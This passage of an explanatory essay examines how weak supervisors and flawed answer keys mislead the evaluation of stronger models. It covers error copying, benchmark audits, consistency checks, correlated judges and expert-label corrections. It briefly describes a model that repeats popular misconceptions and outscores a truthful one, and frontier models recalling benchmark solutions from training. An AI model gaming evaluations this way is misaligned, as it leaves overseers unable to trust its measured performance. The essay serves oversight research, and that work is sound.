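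The researchers built a benchmark from 15 of the shifts that ordinary fine-tuning handled badly. These include easy-to-hard shifts in programming and general instructions, so success on the puzzles didn't extend to every subject. The best method was to look for a direction in the model's activations that separates good responses from bad ones. On average, this closed about a quarter of the gap between the no-training rule's performance and what the model could achieve with data from the target task, compared with about a twelfth for ordinary fine-tuning. It was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts.

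Larger models did better on the shifts that were merely large, but not on those designed to expose a wrong rule. The models had 3 to 30 billion parameters and are far behind today's best, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but the experiment's main lesson doesn't depend on them. Success on hard problems shows that a student learned the intended rule only if the test includes problems where a plausible wrong rule gives a different answer.

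### Are human errors easier to copy?

In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. This is encouraging, but it may be a result of using small models as supervisors. A large model was never trained to predict a small model's mistakes, so they can be almost as hard for it to predict as random errors. But it was trained to predict common human misconceptions, which appear throughout its training text.

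Burns and colleagues showed that the type of error matters by holding the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changing which questions it got wrong. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its errors exactly and barely improved on it. When they instead flipped the same number of labels at random, the student became much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. They also tried putting all the errors on the longest questions, and the student learned this pattern much faster than it learned a small model's errors.

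Another experiment made imitation trivial by adding a sentence to each question that gave the supervisor's opinion. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. A student that can predict its supervisor's answer almost perfectly is in a similar position, even though in practice it isn't given the answer.

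The description-length example suggests why familiar errors are so easy to learn. With a 2% rate of systematic error, each easy label favors the supervisor's rule over the truth by about 0.14 bits. Suppose a student needs 5,000 more bits to describe a small model's quirks than to describe the truth, but only 100 more to select "what people would say", which it already represents. The student would then switch to the small model's rule after about 35,000 labels, but to the human rule after about 700. The 5,000 and 100 are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for any language model.

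Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third-grade children supervise the strongest models. That would replace the small model with people, but it wouldn't show whether students copy human errors because they are familiar or because they follow a simple pattern. An experiment that separates these explanations would train copies of the same student on four sets of labels for the same yes-or-no questions:

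1. People's answers.
2. A small model's answers.
3. Correct answers with random flips.
4. Answers that follow a made-up misconception, which nobody has written about but which is as regular as the human ones.

All four sets should be equally accurate at each level of difficulty. To match the regularity of the errors, the researchers could train a simple classifier from scratch and check that it predicts the human and made-up errors equally well. They would then measure the share of the supervisor's errors that each student repeats on new questions, and subtract the share that a student trained on correct labels gets wrong anyway, since the student may have learned the same misconceptions in pretraining. With supervisors that are 70% accurate, about 1,700 test questions would contain 500 errors, enough to detect a ten-point difference in copying.

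If students repeated human errors much more often than made-up ones, familiarity would be the likely cause. The difference should then grow as students get larger and predict people better, and results from experiments with small models as supervisors would be too optimistic. If students repeated human and made-up errors equally often, and both more often than a small model's errors, regularity would be the cause. Researchers could then make their experiments more realistic by choosing supervisors with more regular errors. If students repeated human errors no more often than a small model's, Burns and colleagues' results would be a better guide to human supervision than they feared.

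## Measuring performance beyond the supervisor

The experiments so far all score students against an answer key. On problems that nobody can solve more reliably than the supervisor, a developer's only key may be the supervisor's own labels. Mistakes in those labels can make a student's score too low, because some right answers are marked wrong, or too high, because the student gets credit for repeating the supervisor's mistakes.

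### How a faulty key changes the score

On a yes-or-no question, the student and the label disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. If both are wrong, they agree and the student scores a point. The share of questions on which only the student is wrong is the student's error rate minus the share on which both are wrong, and the same goes for the label. Adding the two gives

measured error = student error + label error − 2 × (share on which both are wrong)

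In the running example, labelers are right 80% of the time on noisy questions and 30% of the time on traps, which make up a fifth of the hard questions. Suppose the test has one label per hard question. The table compares a student that always gives the true answer with one that gives whichever answer most labelers would choose.

| Student | True error | Label error | Both wrong | Measured error | Score |
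|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Copies the majority | 20% | 30% | 14% | 22% | 78% |

The truthful student is 20 points more accurate than the copying student but scores eight points lower. Collecting more labels per question widens this gap in scores. If the answer key is the majority answer of a very large panel, the truthful student scores 80% and the copying student scores 100%.

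Random mistakes do much less harm. If the student's mistakes are unrelated to the key's, the share on which both are wrong is the product of the two error rates, and

measured error = label error + (1 − 2 × label error) × student error

As long as the labels are right more than half the time, this formula preserves the ranking of students, and a developer who knows the label error can use it to calculate a student's true error. It also implies that no student can score above the labels' accuracy, which is 70% here. A score of 78% is therefore a warning sign, since a measured error below the label error means that more than half of the student's mistakes coincide with mistakes in the labels.

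If we assume nothing about which of the model's mistakes coincide with mistakes in the labels, the measured accuracy can differ from the true accuracy by up to the label error. With labels that are 70% accurate, a score of 78% is compatible with a true accuracy from 48% to 92%, and a score of 70% with one from 40% to 100%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the ranking of students can reverse completely when a model supplies the labels. Suppose every student is right wherever that model is right. Students are then wrong only where the labels are also wrong, so a student's measured error is the label error minus its true error. With a label error of 30%, students that are truly 100%, 90% and 80% accurate score 70%, 80% and 90%. The assumption is extreme, but Dorner and colleagues cite evidence that better classifiers tend to be right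 on most of the questions that worse ones get right. When they used Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to label that test for ten leading models of mid-2024, the ranking changed a lot but didn't fully reverse.

They also show that if a developer knows only that the supervisor is right at a rate r for every student, the ranking of two students is guaranteed only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). To guarantee the ranking of two students whose scores differ by two percentage points, the supervisor would have to be right more than 99% of the time.

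When a question has many possible answers, two wrong answers can differ, so a student rarely gets credit for a mistake unless the key contains the same one. Errors in the key therefore mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

### What audits of answer keys have found

Experts write the answer keys for the hardest benchmarks, and they also make mistakes. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the company released a new version in June. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the number of problems it corrected or removed.

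| Difficulty | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of the company's posts, the corrections raised models' scores and left their ranking broadly the same. We would expect this if the faulty reference answers mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong, and did so about equally for every model.

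In programming benchmarks, the answer key is a set of hidden tests that a model's code has to pass. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real software projects, and three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks its o3 model failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the audited tasks materially flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name missing from the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description.

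Those flawed tasks, about 82 of them, make up 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would therefore score 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, it used the software's release notes in its written reasoning to supply a parameter that the task description didn't require. The audit found that every frontier model tested could recall some solutions or task details from training. Memorisation can therefore raise scores on the same tasks where faulty tests would otherwise reject correct solutions.

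OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken ones (27.4% of all tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the number at 249 (34.1%). Some tests were too strict, while others checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered insufficient checking the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

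The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least ten points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of those solutions may have been correct, but the tests can't show which.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across many subjects. In 2025, the research company FutureHouse used human experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature to check the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the answers, supported about half, and left the rest open to interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question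 and didn't have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, later did its own check and estimated the error rate at 18%.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 items as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions affected only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. The next table shows percentage accuracy before and after revision. The last two columns cover only items where the reviewers changed the question or the answer.

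| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The order of these models stayed the same on the full exam, but GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first on the changed items. However, Zhai and colleagues also used models to propose and check corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if the models' shared mistakes influenced any of the new answers, the revised key would mark some wrong answers as correct and overstate the models' performance.

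### Are the hardest items the worst?

FrontierMath offers the cleanest comparison, because it assigned its tiers independently of any model's failures. The share of faulty problems was no higher in Tier 4 than in the easier tiers, and with only 50 problems in Tier 4, the small difference could easily be chance. However, Epoch AI removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 and only 5 of the 128 in the other tiers. It doesn't explain why, but faults in research-level problems may be harder to repair.

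If we define the hardest items as those that models fail, items with wrong answer keys will be overrepresented among them. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the candidate questions for an exam have wrong answers in the key, and that a model answers 90% of the sound questions correctly but never matches a wrong key. If the exam-writer keeps only the questions the model fails, 34% of the answers in the exam's key will be wrong. If the model answers 97% of the sound questions correctly, 64% will be wrong.

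This probably explains much of what the audits found. Humanity's Last Exam sought questions that frontier models would fail, and Ríos blames this selection for the high error rate. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified likewise covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. As students improve, a growing share of their remaining failures will come from faults in the answer key, even if the key gets no worse.

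Harder questions may also leave more answers that nobody can judge right or wrong, and an audit can only count the errors its reviewers can recognise. Among the items that Zhai and colleagues didn't accept as released, reviewers judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong, but they couldn't reach a verdict on about two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities.

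### Proofs, outcomes and hidden answers

Answers to some problems can be checked without relying on anyone's judgment. Epoch AI tests models on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved when the tests began. People and AI systems have since solved 17 of them, and some of the solutions have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The tested models could not have memorised any of the solutions, because their training data predate the first one.

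A verified proof removes doubt about the reasoning, provided that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. But it doesn't give an error rate. If a model fails to prove a claim, the claim may be false, or it may be true but too difficult for the model to prove. Most questions outside mathematics and software also have no formal statement.

Later events can also settle a question, as when a forecast comes due, but relying on them assumes that the outcomes we see are representative. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the example of a model that predicts whether suspects will reoffend. If a court jails the suspects it considers dangerous, nobody learns whether the model's predictions about them were right, so testing the model on released suspects introduces another covariate shift.

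Developers who can't wait can instead test the supervisor on questions whose answers they know but hide from it. They measure how often it accepts the student's right and wrong responses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used this approach with nine language models, which judged other models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions. They compared the verdicts with those models' accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

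One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rated the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67% correct. Their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%, so the judge ranked the less accurate model higher. Across all nine judges, a model got higher ratings the more its mistakes resembled the judge's, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* corrects a judge's scores using its acceptance rates, but these rates depend on which model wrote the answers. If the written answers were as accurate as the multiple-choice ones, the Qwen judge must have accepted at least 51% of the small Qwen model's wrong answers, and could have accepted as few as 33% of Llama's. A correction based on one student may therefore be badly wrong for another. It may also be wrong for harder questions, since questions with known answers are usually easier.

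### Looking for contradictions

A developer can sometimes prove that a student has made a mistake without knowing any of the correct answers. If a student model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Fluri and colleagues call this a consistency check. They look for a relation between questions that implies a relation between the true answers, then search for cases where the student's answers violate that second relation. Each violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though it doesn't show which.

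They tested Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess far better than any person. Its game results measure its overall strength, but people can't reliably grade its evaluation of a single position. The program scores each position from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win. Yet in 6.1% of 200,000 such positions, the program's scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1, and in 0.09% they differed by more than 0.5.

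In one position from a master-level game, the chess program Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%. The move was a blunder that let White force checkmate, so comparing the two estimates, a test that a beginner could understand, exposed an error in a superhuman player. An algorithm that searched for inconsistent positions found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Letting Leela search eight times as much reduced the failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

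Language models made cruder mistakes. GPT-4 predicted that sporting records would get worse in some years, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail after the researchers added crimes to the suspect's record. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models contradict themselves.

Contradictions give a lower limit on the error rate but no upper limit. If a developer sorts questions into separate pairs and the student's answers contradict each other in 10% of the pairs, at least 5% of its answers are wrong. But the copying student in the running example can answer that a flawed proof is sound, that it has no flaw, and that everything that follows from it is true. It would pass every check with a true error rate of 20%. The method depends on false answers being harder to keep consistent than true ones.

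### Supervisors that make different mistakes

If several supervisors err independently, a developer can estimate their accuracy from how often they disagree. The models of labeler skill that start from a consensus work in roughly this way. In the running example, two labelers disagree on 34% of the hard questions. A developer who assumes that they are equally accurate and err independently solves

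2 × label error × (1 − label error) = 0.34

and concludes that the label error is about 21.7%, when it is really 30%. If the developer then uses this estimate to correct the students' scores, the truthful student's accuracy comes out as 85.4% and the copying student's as 99.5%. The gap between them was eight points before the correction and is about 14 points after it, still in the wrong direction.

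One way to make errors more independent would be to combine models from different companies. Goel and colleagues measured how similar models' mistakes are with a statistic that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. For two labelers in the running example, observed agreement is 66% and expected agreement is 58%, so the statistic is 0.19.

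Researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. On two broad benchmarks, mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

Errors in the answer key could produce some of this pattern. Suppose two models make unrelated mistakes on yes-or-no questions and 5% of the answers in the key are wrong. The statistic is only 0.03 if both models are truly 70% accurate, but 0.45 if they are 95% accurate, because most of their apparent shared errors are then questions that both got right. This effect was probably small in the study by Goel and colleagues, since Llama 3.1 70B got only about half the questions right on one of the two benchmarks.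 It would matter much more on a benchmark that models have nearly mastered. In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch found shared errors among newer judges, which is consistent with the results of Goel and colleagues.

Overlapping errors also limit training. In 12 pairs of small models tested on 15 tasks, Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from a weaker supervisor's labels when the two models' mistakes were less alike. The students also correctly answered 42% of the questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. The usual ceiling for performance gap recovered, which is the score of a student trained on correct labels, is therefore too low, since a student could in principle combine its own knowledge with the supervisor's.

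### A few expert labels

The most direct remedy is to buy true labels for a small random sample of hard questions and use them to correct the supervisor's scores. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The estimate is

supervisor's average score on all questions + average of (true score − supervisor's score) on the sample

This gives the copying student 78% plus a correction that averages two points, or 80%, and the truthful student 70% plus 30 points, or 100%. The ranking is now correct, however biased the supervisor is.

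Dorner and colleagues ask how many expert labels the supervisor's cheap ones can save. With unlimited supervisor labels, and the best possible weighting of the two sources, n expert labels are worth

n / (1 − r²)

expert labels on their own, where r is the correlation between the true score and the supervisor's score. Their main theorem shows that if the supervisor is no more accurate than the student, this is at most 2n. So once a student has overtaken its supervisor, unlimited labels from that supervisor can at best halve the number of expert labels the developer needs. In experiments on MMLU and on a test of chatbot replies, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

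The saving in expert labels can be far smaller. When labelers grade the copying student, they agree with 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, so the correlation between their agreement and correctness is about 0.1. A thousand expert labels plus any number of supervisor labels are then worth about 1,009 expert labels. Without the optimal weighting, adding the supervisor's labels would nearly double the variance of the estimate.

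The number of expert labels needed depends on the question. Estimating an accuracy of 80% to within two percentage points takes about 1,500. Exposing the copying student takes far fewer, because on 20 random hard questions it has only a 1.2% chance of getting all 20 right. If the developer only wants to know which of two students is better, they need expert labels only where the students disagree, since the other questions add the same amount to both scores.

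All of this assumes that the expert labels are true, which the audits give reason to doubt. Comparing two students on yes-or-no questions requires a weaker assumption. Exactly one student is right on each question where they disagree (in the running example, these are the traps). Given enough labels, the experts will therefore rank the students correctly if the experts are right on more than half of those questions.
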